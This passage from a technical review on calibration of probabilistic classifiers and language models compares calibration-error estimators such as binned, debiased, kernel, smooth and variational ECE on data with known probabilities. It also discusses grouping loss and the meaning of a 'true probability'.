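Soft targets contain more information per example, and the main hard-target runs used about ten times as many training steps. But with equal numbers of steps, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Both worked on 12 types of distribution that did not occur in training, including one with four separate peaks. A typical model's error, measured by the Wasserstein distance between 1,000 samples and the target, fell to between a half and a quarter of its original value. This distance ignores which input each output belongs to, which is appropriate here because all 1,000 samples come from the same prompt.

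The gains partly carried over to ordinary language. When asked repeatedly for a random city, animal or food, Qwen3-14B gave distinct answers 11 per cent of the time before soft-target training and 49 per cent after it. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers under both methods. But no one has defined the true distribution of "a random city", so greater variety does not show that the models came closer to it.

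One of the language tasks has a known target, because the models had to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer equally often in positions A, B, C and D. For GPT-OSS-20B, the total variation distance from equal frequencies fell from 0.17 to 0.06 with soft targets, but far fewer of its outputs were usable questions. Most other models also improved, though some got worse.

Baldelli and colleagues call all of this "calibration", but none of their six kinds of test requires a model to report the probability of an uncertain event. The training also substantially lowered scores on grade-school arithmetic problems, possibly because it involved giving short answers without reasoning.

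## How accurate are calibration estimators when the right answer is known?

Estimators of calibration error are fairly accurate when a model is clearly miscalibrated and the test set is large. They are much less accurate for well-calibrated models, where binned ECE is usually too high and newer estimates that rely on held-out data are usually too low.

Researchers found this by testing estimators on data for which they knew the calibrated value C, though not always the true class probability Q.

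### Alternatives to plain binning

The debiased estimator keeps the bins but subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would produce on average. In the form that Berta and colleagues use, it is

debiased squared error = Σ_m (n_m / n) · [(ȳ_m − s̄_m)² − ȳ_m(1 − ȳ_m)/(n_m − 1)].

Suppose Model A predicts 0.7 for 100 cases, of which 64 are positive. The squared gap is 0.0036, and the estimator subtracts 0.0023 from it. If 68 are positive, the squared gap is 0.0004 and the result is negative. Over many test sets, these results average to zero, which is Model A's true error. The estimator still misses errors that cancel within a bin.

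Roelofs and colleagues proposed a "sweep" estimator that chooses the number of bins automatically. It increases the number of equal-mass bins as long as the share of positives never falls from one bin to the next. If C rises with S, a fall suggests that the bins have become small enough for chance to dominate.

Kernel estimators replace bins with weighted averages. To estimate C for a prediction of 0.7, they average the labels of all other inputs, giving more weight to those with predictions closer to 0.7. The calibration error is then the average distance between these estimates and the predictions. A bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall with distance and plays much the same role as bin width. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable L_p Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, take the weights from beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1,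 and from their multi-class counterpart, Dirichlet distributions. The Dirichlet weights let them compare whole lists of probabilities without binning them. They prove that the estimate approaches the true error as the data grow, if the density of the predictions is smooth. The method compares every pair of inputs, so doubling the test set quadruples the computation.

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, smooths the errors instead of the labels. It places each difference Y − S at the position of its prediction between 0 and 1, spreads it out with a bell curve, and adds up the curves. The result is the area between this sum and zero, divided by the number of inputs. The method uses the bell curve width that equals the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

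Smooth ECE can differ greatly from the calibration error even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, predictions lie between 0.49 and 0.51, all inputs with predictions below 0.5 are positive, and all those with predictions above 0.5 are negative. The calibration error is about 0.5, but smooth ECE is only about 0.045 because positive and negative differences lie so close together that they largely cancel. The low value is defensible because moving each prediction by at most 0.01, to exactly 0.5, would make the model calibrated. But this means smooth ECE partly measures how far predictions must move to become calibrated, which is different from the calibration error.

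The variational estimator measures how much recalibration lowers a model's loss. With unlimited data, the best correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration loss, E(S − C)². So a tester can fit a correction g on some of the test cases and use the others to calculate the average of

(S − Y)² − (g(S) − Y)².

The cases must be different ones, because a correction looks better than it is on the labels used to fit it. Berta and colleagues fit the correction on four fifths of the test set, apply it to the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every case has had its turn. For a given prediction, the expected result is

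(S − C)² − (g(S) − C)².

An imperfect correction can therefore only make the estimate too low on average.

No fixed proper scoring rule yields the absolute error |S − C| in this way, so Berta and colleagues let the scoring rule depend on the prediction. With two classes, they average a term that equals Y − S if the correction raises the prediction and S − Y if it lowers it. The expected value of this term is exactly |S − C| if the correction moves the prediction towards C, and −|S − C| if it moves the prediction the wrong way.

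Berta and colleagues call this estimator V-ECE when the correction starts with temperature scaling and refines it with decision trees. Counting only the cases where the correction makes a prediction less extreme measures overconfidence separately from underconfidence. On synthetic data with a known relation between S and C, this method correctly identified the direction of the error in all three scenarios they tried.

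### Early simulations

Roelofs and colleagues based their simulated models on ten sets of predictions by image classifiers, covering four network designs and three image collections. For each set of predictions, they fitted a beta distribution to the confidence in the top choice and a smooth curve to the relation between confidence and accuracy. They drew test sets of different sizes from these fitted curves and averaged each estimator's results over 1,000 test sets.

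The sweep estimator had the smallest bias overall, on average about 30 per cent smaller than the debiased estimator's with equal-mass bins. The debiased estimator was better than the sweep estimator for perfectly calibrated models. The kernel estimator tested had by far the largest bias on the fitted curves but the smallest on perfectly calibrated models. The researchers reject it because a tester does not know beforehand which kind of model is being tested.

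These data suit the sweep estimator particularly well because it assumes that C rises with S, and every curve that Roelofs and colleagues fitted does so by construction. On a model whose calibration curve goes up and down, the sweep might stop early and miss errors that cancel out within wide bins. The simulation cannot show how often real models have such curves.

They also examined how large an error must be before a test can detect it, using evenly spread predictions and allowing a false alarm for 5 per cent of perfectly calibrated models. Detecting a calibration error of 2 per cent took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10 per cent to be detected. The sweep estimator missed fewer miscalibrated models than ordinary binned ECE, especially with fewer than 10,000 cases, but it still needed large samples to detect small errors.

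A biased estimate can also lead to a bad choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten sets of predictions, Roelofs and colleagues chose among three methods by binned ECE, by the sweep estimator, and by an error calculated from fitted curves. Binned ECE led to the same choice as the curves in three cases, and the sweep estimator did in seven. The curves were fitted to real data here, so they are a reasonable reference, but nobody knows the correct choice for certain.

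Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, studied much smaller test sets, of 30 to 500 cases. They created 45 artificial tasks with two, five or seven classes, with each class a mixture of four normal distributions. On each task they trained four types of model (logistic regression, naive Bayes, a support vector classifier and a random forest) on three training sets of 300 cases each, which gave 540 classifiers. For each classifier and test-set size, they drew 200 test sets and recorded the relative error that each estimator exceeded in only 5 per cent of them.

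For confidence in the top choice, a kernel method with a standard bandwidth rule was best at almost every sample size, although many estimators performed similarly above 300 cases. For the probabilities of separate classes, the best method depended on the sample size. With fewer than 100 cases, equal-mass bins worked best when each case counted partly towards two neighbouring bins and the number of bins was the square root of the number of cases. With more cases, a small fixed number of these bins worked better.

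The kernel method did well in Posocco and Bonnefoy's study but badly in the one by Roelofs and colleagues. Both papers point to the same explanation, which is that kernel methods struggle when predictions cluster near 0 or 1. Predictions from the image classifiers that Roelofs and colleagues studied typically cluster this way, and Posocco and Bonnefoy suspect that clustering also explains the weaker results for separate classes in their own study.

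The normal distributions determine Q exactly, but Posocco and Bonnefoy estimated the "true" calibration error from labels, with 2,000 bins and two million cases. This method would give about 0.01 instead of zero for a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions. This bias is smaller for models with large errors, and averaging Q instead of the labels would have reduced it. The paper also reports a relative error of around 10 per cent on the smallest test sets, which is hard to believe. With 30 labels, the share of positives alone has a standard error of up to 0.09, almost half of a calibration error as large as 0.2.

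### Real predictions with new labels

Smooth curves and normal distributions may not reproduce how real models are miscalibrated. Berta and colleagues therefore kept the predictions of real classifiers and replaced only the labels. The classifiers come from eight model families, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, trained on 22 tabular data sets with two classes and 21 with 3 to 26 classes. This gives 176 binary and 168 multi-class classifiers.

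For each classifier, Berta and colleagues had at least 8,000 predictions with real labels, separate from the test set. They used up to 10,000 of these as examples for TabICLv2, a neural network that learns from tables. It predicted the label from the classifier's prediction alone, which gave them a calibration map that estimates how often the class occurs for each prediction S. They then applied the map to the test set, which had between 915 and 10,177 cases, and drew new labels from the resulting probabilities. If the map assigns 0.64 to a prediction of 0.7, each test case with that prediction gets a positive label with probability 0.64.

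The map is exactly right for the new labels because it generated them, even if it may be a poor estimate of the real relation between S and C. The calibration error is therefore the average distance between the predictions and the map's values. Unlike the curves in the earlier simulation, the map can both rise and fall. None of the estimators uses TabICLv2, so none benefits from sharing its assumptions.

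Berta and colleagues drew new labels three times for each classifier and compared 17 estimators on the binary ones. The median true error of the binary classifiers was only 0.012, which makes the test difficult. With 15 bins and 4,000 cases, even a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions would have a binned ECE of about 0.02 by chance.

| Absolute calibration error, two classes | Share of draws with an estimate above the truth |
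|---|---|
| Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same cases | 69 to 98% |
| Variational estimators evaluated on held-out cases | 13 to 34% |

An estimator can be accurate even if it is consistently biased. For absolute error, ordinary binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins tended to be too high and V-ECE too low, but the two were statistically tied in accuracy. A variational estimator with a simple three-parameter correction was slightly more accurate than both. For squared error, V-ECE was more accurate than every other estimator except a variational one with a different simple correction.

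With more than two classes, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate of five estimators. It exceeded the true error on only 5 to 10 per cent of draws, whereas the kernel estimator of Popordanoska and colleagues exceeded it on 99 per cent. When Berta and colleagues instead used the same kernel averages to correct the predictions and measured how much the loss fell, the overestimation disappeared, but the typical estimate was only half the true absolute error. Much of the kernel method's overestimation therefore comes from counting every distance between the average and the prediction as miscalibration, even when it arises by chance.

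An estimator that overstates every model's calibration error can still rank the models correctly. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight binary models on each data set, the smooth ECE ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the true ranking, compared with 0.62 for V-ECE. With more than two classes, V-ECE gave the best ranking. Someone who only wants to choose the better of two binary classifiers may therefore prefer an estimator that misstates the size of the error.

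The paper's text and tables give somewhat different results, perhaps because they come from different runs. In the tables, the held-out estimators exceed the true value on 6 to 27 per cent of draws, the debiased estimator ties with V-ECE on squared error, and equal-mass ECE is significantly less accurate than V-ECE on absolute error. The text and tables show the same difference in direction between the two groups of estimators, but the exact order of the best estimators is uncertain.

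The benchmark has other limits. The map contains random errors from its own training, which may make it rougher than the real relation and harder for every estimator to recover. All the data are tabular, so the results may not carry over to image classifiers or language models. Such relabelled data also have no grouping loss, because Q equals C for every input.

### Why squared error is harder to recover

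V-ECE typically recovered 84 per cent of the true absolute error in the binary benchmark, but only 37 per cent of the squared error (48 per cent according to the detailed tables). Model B, which predicts 0.8 for inputs whose calibrated value is 0.7, illustrates why. Its absolute error on these inputs is 0.1 and its squared error is 0.01. The table gives the expected estimate for these inputs under different corrections.

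| Corrected value g(0.8) | Estimate of absolute error | Estimate of squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | −0.1 | −0.0044 |
| 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.0036 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.0100 |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.0125 |

The expected estimate of the absolute error is exact as long as the correction lies on the right side of the prediction, but any inaccuracy in the correction lowers the expected estimate of the squared error. This matters most when the model is nearly calibrated. If the true gap is 0.012 and the correction is off by 0.01, the expected estimate of the squared error is 0.000044, less than a third of the true 0.000144, while that of the absolute error is still exact.

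When S and C are almost equal, the correction often moves a prediction the wrong way, but the resulting error is only twice the small distance between them. When the distance is large, the right direction is easier to find. This also explains why simple corrections did well on the absolute error.

A better estimator could reduce the remaining bias but never remove it. Berta and colleagues prove this for a model that always predicts 0.5. If the class has frequency θ, the true error is |θ − 0.5|. The average result of any estimator based on n labels is a polynomial in θ, because the probability of each possible number of positives is a polynomial in θ. But |θ − 0.5| has a kink at 0.5, so it is not a polynomial, and no estimator can equal it on average for every θ. The squared error, (θ − 0.5)², is a polynomial, so the debiased estimator can be right on average.

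Because V-ECE tends to be too low, a value near zero may only mean that the correction failed to detect the miscalibration. This is a drawback for someone deciding whether a model is safe to use, though a value clearly above zero is still good evidence of miscalibration.

### Estimating the spread of Q from repeated labels

Several independent labels per input can show how much Q varies among inputs with the same prediction. Dai and colleagues tested a method that uses k labels per input, which are easy to draw in a simulation. The method groups inputs by their predictions, calculates the share of positive labels for each input, and uses the distribution of these shares in each group as its estimate of Q's distribution there.

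With few labels, the shares are much more spread out than the true probabilities. Suppose Q is 0.5 for every input in a group and each input has k = 2 labels. The share of positives is then 0 for a quarter of the inputs, 0.5 for half and 1 for the other quarter. Even with unlimited inputs, the shares would have to move by an average of 0.25 to match the true probabilities. With 50 labels per input, the average would be about 0.06.

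Dai and colleagues found the same problem in their simulated credit data with the most hidden information. With 2,000 inputs, two labels per input and ten groups, the estimated distribution was 0.017 away from the one that two labels would give with unlimited inputs, but 0.144 away from the distribution of Q. A tester who knew only the labels would see an excellent fit. More labels per input narrowed the difference.

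The fault lies partly in using the raw shares, because two labels already contain exact information about the spread of Q. For a given input, both labels are positive with probability Q², so

Var(Q | S) = P(both labels positive | S) − C².

For Model A's prediction of 0.7, half of the inputs have Q = 0.9 and half have Q = 0.5. If each input has two independent labels, both are positive in (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 53 per cent of cases. Subtracting 0.7² = 0.49 from 0.53 gives the grouping loss at this prediction, 0.04. So two labels per input are enough to estimate the grouping loss, but not to recover the whole distribution of Q.

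Estimates of the Bayes error can also be misleading. Dai and colleagues tested methods that classify each case in one half of a sample by the labels of the most similar cases in the other half. Standard formulas turn the error rate into a lower and an upper bound on the Bayes error. The formulas assume that the nearest cases are practically identical, which is far from true when each case has many features. In the peer-review world with all qualities visible, the Bayes error is 0.034, but if the nearest neighbour gave the wrong label 20 per cent of the time, the usual formula would give a "lower bound" of 0.11. With 4,000 cases, both bounds were often above the true value. Leaving out the irrelevant facts reduced the problem but did not solve it.

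### Does the truth get the best score?

Dai and colleagues also estimated the multicalibration error of the true probabilities. For every combination of a group and one of ten bins, they added up Y − S over the test cases in it and divided by the size of the whole test set. The largest absolute value is the multicalibration error. Peer review has 53 groups plus the whole population, so there are up to 540 combinations.

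The true probabilities have an exact error of zero, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size in both worlds tested. Taking the largest of many deviations makes this overestimate worse. For example, if a combination holds a tenth of 1,000 cases, with an average Q(1 − Q) of 0.2, its measured deviation has a standard deviation of 0.0045 even if every prediction is right. Among 100 independent combinations like this, the largest deviation would typically be about 0.012.

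The estimates approached the correct values as the samples grew, and a logistic regression scored much better than a model that always predicts the base rate. A positive score for the true probabilities doesn't distort comparisons between models as long as the measure is truthful, meaning that every other set of predictions scores at least as high on average.

Binned ECE is not truthful. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with n inputs whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. One model predicts exactly these values, and another always predicts 0.5. The table gives the expected scores for n = 1,000.

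| | True probabilities | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, grouping only identical predictions | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Squared measure of Lu and colleagues | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |

The constant prediction is practically calibrated, so its score should be low. The true probabilities should score at least as low, but their binned ECE is almost four times as high. They are spread over many bins, each with its own chance deviation, while the constant prediction puts all 1,000 labels into one bin, where the deviations cancel. Anyone who selects models by binned ECE may therefore choose a less informative model.

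Lu and colleagues repair this by squaring the sum of the errors in each bin:

squared measure = (1/n²) · Σ_bins (Σ_(i in bin) (S_i − Y_i))².

Binned ECE takes the absolute value of the same sums and divides by n. To see why squaring helps, write S_i − Y_i as (S_i − Q_i) + (Q_i − Y_i). The second part is pure chance, averages to zero and is independent across inputs. The expected value of the measure is therefore

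(1/n²) · Σ_bins (Σ_(i in bin) (S_i − Q_i))² + (1/n²) · Σ_i Q_i(1 − Q_i).

The last term is the same for all predictions and all choices of bins. The other term is never negative, and is zero if every prediction equals Q. So no model can beat the true probabilities on average, though a calibrated model may tie them, as the constant prediction does here. If the 1,000 inputs were a random sample, the constant prediction would score 0.00025, because the average of Q in its single bin would also vary by chance.

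Squaring does not make a measure truthful if it covers only a model's confidence in its top choice, because the model's report can change which class is scored. Suppose three classes have true probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A model that reports 1/3 for each, and breaks the tie in favour of the second class, states the correct probability for its choice. Its chance term is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22, less than the 0.25 for an honest report. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding the model's error rate divided by n. Before division by n, the expected scores are then 0.75 for the honest report and 0.89 for the uniform one.

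One test of the truthful measures used nine image classifiers, with 5,000 test pictures in 100 classes and predictions saved at many stages of training. With the usual confidence measure, changing the number of bins could make more accurate versions of a network appear less calibrated. The truthful measures gave a stable ranking of the versions, with lower error for more accurate ones.

This stability does not show that the more accurate versions are better calibrated. For a calibrated model tested on random inputs, the expected squared measure is E[C(1 − C)]/n, which is the Brier score divided by n. The measure therefore ranks nearly calibrated models mostly by how informative their predictions are, which may be a good way to choose a model. Lu and colleagues also limit their guarantee to models that are close to calibrated, and warn that it may fail for language models whose later training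 has distorted their probabilities.

All of this assumes that a model makes its predictions before anyone sees the labels. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has more opportunity to manipulate the score. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence with three equal parts: fair coin tosses, then all negatives, then all positives. Suppose each part has 100 outcomes and 56 of the tosses are positive. An honest forecaster, who predicts 0.5 for each toss, 0 throughout the second part and 1 throughout the third, gets an ECE of 0.02. A dishonest one keeps predicting 0.5 for the first 12 outcomes of the second part, although they are certain to be negative. Now 56 of the 112 forecasts of 0.5 are followed by a positive, and the ECE is zero.

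Gokul and colleagues prove that any measure that distinguishes calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in the long run must allow some such gain in this setting. But they also construct measures for which the possible gain shrinks almost exponentially as the sequence gets longer.

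## What carries over to data whose true probabilities are unknown?

Mathematical results about calibration carry over to real data. The size of an error or the ranking of two models may not, because both can depend on the generator that produced the data. With real data that have one label per input, nobody can determine the true probabilities of individual inputs without further assumptions, however many inputs are labeled.

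### Why more labels are not enough

Suppose a method uses labeled data to compute an interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6, that contains the true probability Q of a new input at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the relation between inputs and labels. Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that if the same input never occurs twice, such intervals stay wide unless Q is usually close to 0 or 1.

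Two imaginary worlds show why. In the coin world, every label is a fresh coin toss, so Q is 0.5 for every input. In the list world, someone has drawn a trillion inputs from the same population in advance and given each a permanent probability, chosen at random between 0 and 1. Every case is a random entry from this list, and its label is positive with that entry's probability. A statistician with 10,000 cases can tell the worlds apart only if some entry appears twice, and the chance of that is at most about 1 in 10,000.

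In the list world, the interval must contain the new entry's probability at least 90 per cent of the time. The data almost never contain information about that probability, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the interval must cover about 90 per cent of the range on average. The data look the same in the coin world, so they lead to the same interval, although the true probability is exactly 0.5. A longer list makes repeats as rare as we like, so the average length is at least 0.9 for any number of labels. If Q is 0.1 everywhere, the minimum average length is 0.5.

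The list world is implausible because two almost identical borrowers could have default probabilities of 0.02 and 0.97. Assuming that Q changes smoothly with the input rules out such a world, but learning can still be very slow. According to Barber, methods that average the labels of nearby inputs have an error proportional to n^(−1/(2+d)) for n cases and d features. Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data with two features, and about four million times as much with 20. If Q follows a logistic model with few features, four times as much data is enough. Intervals that rely on such an assumption are valid only if it is true.

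Inputs that occur more than once also help. Suppose two cases have the same input, and their labels Y₁ and Y₂ are independent given that input. For any prediction S,

E[(S − Y₁)(S − Y₂)] = (S − Q)²,

so pairs of labels are enough to estimate a model's mean squared pointwise error without knowing a single Q. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, use a statistic that reduces to this product when an input occurs twice. They show that if there are M equally common inputs, intervals can become narrow once n² is much larger than M. With 10,000 cases and a million possible inputs, we would expect about 50 pairs, even though 99 per cent of the possible inputs never appear. The method doesn't reveal individual probabilities. It starts from a guess for each input, estimates how wrong the guesses are on average, and puts the same margin around all of them.

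The calibrated value C is much easier to estimate because it is an average over a group. If 1,000 independent test cases share the prediction 0.7, the share of positives among them has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within 0.043 of C, whatever the data. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) find that, even without assumptions about the data's distribution, a tester can guarantee calibration for models that sort inputs into separate groups, as binning does, though the guarantee covers only each group's average and not its individual members.

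### What is a "true probability" without a generator?

When data are simulated, the generator determines the true probabilities, Q. Data on real borrowers don't come from a generator that someone wrote, so "this borrower's true probability of default" can have several meanings.

A true probability can mean a long-run frequency, such as the share of defaults among an endless supply of borrowers with the same description. This requires choosing a population. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that the meaning becomes less clear when people mean the frequency in a process other than the one that produced their data. For example, a bank might want the probability of default in a normal year when all its records come from a recession.

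Probability can also mean a degree of belief, or how plausible a default is given what someone knows. Grefsrud and colleagues use this definition. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti connects the two meanings. If someone thinks the order of the labels doesn't matter in a sequence that could go on forever, their beliefs about the labels have the same form as beliefs about flips of a coin with an unknown bias. They can then reason about an unknown frequency without claiming that any individual borrower has one.

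Finally, it can mean the chance given a fuller description of the world, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call "objective chance". Two borrowers with identical files might have chances of defaulting of 0.05 and 0.35, because the second works for a company that is about to close. If the two kinds of borrower are equally common, Q given the file is 0.2. A model that predicts 0.2 for both matches Q exactly but is off by 0.15 from each borrower's objective chance.

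When an individual's true probability is unknown, Verma and colleagues write, people in practice replace it with the share of positives in a group whose members they treat as indistinguishable. But a borrower may be a nurse, a homeowner and someone who recently moved, and each of these groups has its own default rate. Philosophers call the choice among them the reference class problem. Calibration avoids this choice by grouping inputs according to their predictions.

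Once a tester has fixed the population and the recorded features, Q is a definite frequency, even if nobody can calculate it, so the tester doesn't have to settle the philosophical question. Testers who choose different features or populations should expect different answers.

### Should a learner match the long-run frequency?

Bayesians object that a learner with little data should not try to match the frequency, as in the earlier example of a single coin toss. *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) goes further, arguing that calibration error can lead evaluators to reject a good model and accept a bad one, even with unlimited test data.

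Gopal's example uses normal distributions, but the coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 shows the same thing. After one positive toss, the ideal learner predicts 0.68 for each later toss. Suppose the coin's bias is 0.8 and the learner's predictions stay fixed during the test. Then 80 per cent of the test tosses are positive, and the calibration error is 0.12, however many tosses there are. If 68 per cent were positive, the calibration error would be zero, but the learner's assumption that the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 would be wrong.

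Gopal recommends posterior predictive checks instead. The tester picks a coin according to the learner's beliefs, simulates the whole test set with that coin, calculates the calibration error, and repeats this many times. With a large test set, the simulated error is about 0.12 in 80 per cent of the simulations and about 0.48 in the rest, so an observed error of 0.12 fits the learner's beliefs but an error of zero does not. The check can be very lenient on models with vague beliefs, because in Gopal a model fails only if the observed value lies outside the whole simulated range. Gopal therefore also reports the width of that range.

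The objection is right about what we can infer from calibration error about a learner's reasoning. But the error of 0.12 still matters to anyone who bets on this coin at odds based on 0.68. Grefsrud and colleagues accept both points. They expect a learner's predictions to match the frequency only where training data are plentiful, because its initial assumptions hardly matter there. Such regions are easy to identify with two features but much harder with hundreds.

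### Many human labels for one input

A borrower defaults or repays only once, but many people can label the same picture or sentence, and the share who choose a class then serves as an estimate of Q. CIFAR-10H contains such labels for small photographs. ChaosNLI contains them for natural-language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another.

With k independent labels, the standard error of this estimate is √(Q(1 − Q)/k). For Q = 0.5 and 50 labels it is 0.07, so a model that predicts exactly 0.5 would appear to be off by about 0.056 on average. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,500 labels per input. Dai and colleagues warn that this noise can hide small differences between similar models. For squared error, though, a tester can subtract the part due to chance and get an accurate result by averaging the rest over many inputs.

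The shares also depend on who labels and how, and collecting more labels does not solve this problem. Dai and colleagues cite Ushio and colleagues (2026) on this point. Suppose that labelers choose among ten classes but click at random 5 per cent of the time. A picture that everyone recognizes then gets a share of 0.955 for its class, and a model that predicts 0.99 looks overconfident.

Even when labelers are careful, the share who choose a class may differ from the probability that the class is correct. If 30 of 50 doctors see a tumor in a scan, the probability that another such doctor will see one is about 0.6, but the probability that the patient has a tumor could be 0.2 or 0.9. The share of labelers is the right target for a model meant to predict human judgments, but not necessarily for one meant to predict facts.

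Recent tests of language models also lack exact target probabilities. According to Dai and colleagues, benchmarks such as a 2025 one by Tomov and colleagues rely on correct answers, judgments about whether a question has an answer, or estimated answer distributions.

### Searching for groups that a model gets wrong

With only one label per input, a tester can still look for groups of inputs that receive the same prediction but have different shares of positives. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this idea to derive a lower bound on the grouping loss, the part of the Brier score that calibration measures do not capture. Their method has five steps.

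1. Sort the test inputs into bins by prediction, for example 15.
2. In each bin, use half of the inputs to train a decision tree that predicts the label. The leaves of the tree divide the bin into regions.
3. On the other half, calculate the share of positives in each region, and the variance of these shares around the share for the whole bin.
4. Subtract the variance that chance would produce.
5. Subtract the variance that arises because each bin contains slightly different predictions, estimated from a smooth curve for C.

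The result is a lower bound because a poor tree misses differences in Q and, after the corrections, does not create false ones on average. For example, half of the inputs for which Model A predicts 0.7 have Q = 0.9 and half have Q = 0.5. A tree that separates them perfectly gives regions with shares of 0.9 and 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, which is the whole grouping loss at this prediction. If a quarter of the inputs in each region belong in the other, the shares are 0.8 and 0.6 and the variance is 0.01.

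The corrections can be as large as the quantity of interest. If Q is 0.7 for every input and each of many regions has 30 cases, chance produces a variance of about 0.007. Grouping evenly spread, calibrated predictions into 15 bins adds 0.0004, and grouping them into two bins adds 0.02. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known Q and a calibrated logistic regression. With enough regions, the corrected estimate was a tight lower bound on the true grouping loss, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

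They then applied it to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and to BART, a language model they fine-tuned to recognize five question topics.

| Models | Inputs like the training data | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 image classifiers | Little or no grouping loss found | Substantial for most models |
| BART | None found on the five training topics | Found on five new topics |

The unfamiliar pictures included corrupted photographs and unusual renditions such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Recalibration did not remove the grouping loss. After recalibration, the network ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall on the renditions, but strongly overconfident for one part of them and underconfident for the other. Another network, ViT L-16, had slightly better accuracy and a lower estimated grouping loss.

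These networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about how large the grouping loss is in current models. Failing to find grouping loss is weak evidence that there is none, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with a large grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that confirming its absence would require an upper bound, which they do not have. The trees used the output of each network's second-to-last layer, so they could not detect differences between inputs that earlier layers had erased.

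In later work, Chidambaram and Ge prefer to split a model's loss into calibration error and sharpness, which measures how informative the predictions are. This split is easier to estimate, but it does not show how much of the remaining loss a better model could avoid. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model in place of Q, but the reference model's own errors then count as grouping loss. If its probabilities are off by 0.1 in random directions, they add 0.01 to the estimated grouping loss even when the true grouping loss is zero.

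*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows how grouping loss can lead to bad decisions. Suppose doctors should treat patients whose risk is at least t, and they treat everyone in a group because its calibrated value C is above t. The true risks in the group can have a variance of up to (C − t)(1 − C) without any of them falling below t. If the variance is larger, the doctors are treating some patients they should not treat. With t = 0.6 and C = 0.7, the limit is 0.03, and Model A's grouping loss at this prediction is 0.04. The paper proves that the loss from these decisions is at least proportional to the amount above the limit, here 0.01. A lower bound on the grouping loss can therefore be enough to show that a model leads to bad decisions, even if nobody knows which patients are affected.

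### Do findings from synthetic data transfer?

Critics of synthetic tests have good arguments. The distributions are often very simple, such as rings of points in which the class depends only on distance. ProbabilityBench uses fixed templates that guarantee a reader can recover every visible fact, while real credit reports can be vague or contradictory. ProbabilityBench also uses invented rules to decide who defaults, so knowledge of how real companies fail may not help a model and may even make it do worse. Tests with real predictions and new labels, such as the one for V-ECE, treat a fitted map as the truth. If the map is smoother or rougher than the real relation between S and C, the test may rank the wrong estimator first.

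The main argument for carrying the results over is that a method that fails on an easy problem with a known answer shouldn't be trusted on a hard problem without one, unless the failure can be explained. Grefsrud and colleagues compare their data to the toy models that natural scientists use to test basic assumptions. They find it noteworthy that many methods gave unusable uncertainty estimates even on such a simple task.

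This argument is stronger for failures than for successes, but a failure can also be an artifact of the test. For example, ten bins miss the error of a model whose calibration curve has exactly ten waves, but few real models are likely to have such a curve. It helps to know why a method failed and whether the same cause exists in real data. ReLU networks make extreme predictions far from their training data because of how they extrapolate, so they will also do so on real inputs. Whether those predictions are wrong depends on the true probabilities there, as the difference between datasets A and B showed.

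Rankings are the least reliable findings to carry over. The Gaussian process's rank changed between datasets A and B, although both come from the same family of distributions. If a ranking changes between such similar generators, we have little reason to expect it to hold for hospital records.

The table pairs results that follow from mathematics with related questions that only particular data can answer.

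| True for any data | Depends on the data |
|---|---|
| With unlimited data, fixed bins never overstate the calibration error. | How much error 15 bins hide |
| With limited data, a calibrated model has a positive binned ECE on average, unless all its predictions are 0 or 1. | Whether chance or real miscalibration dominates |
| Calibration error is never larger than the mean absolute pointwise error. | How far apart the two are |
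| Perfect recalibration removes the calibration loss and cannot reduce the grouping loss. | Which of the two losses is larger |
| No estimator of the absolute calibration error is right on average for every model. | Which estimator is most accurate |

The results on the left concern the population the test cases come from. If a hospital starts to admit different patients, both C and Q can change, and an old test set no longer describes them.

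Some findings carry over only in part. Bai and colleagues' proof that logistic regression is overconfident assumes normally distributed features, but their test on real photographs suggests that the result doesn't require this assumption. The result does depend on the shape of the probability curve, as they showed by constructing an exception.

Another approach is to add known randomness to real tasks. CapBencher (Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes questions with several valid answers and records one at random as correct. If there are two valid answers and each is equally likely to be recorded, a model that hasn't seen the answer key has an expected accuracy of at most 50%. The questions can be as difficult and varied as real ones, and the highest achievable accuracy is still known. But the known probabilities describe only the added randomness, so such a test cannot show how well a model estimates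 the chance that a company defaults or a patient falls ill.
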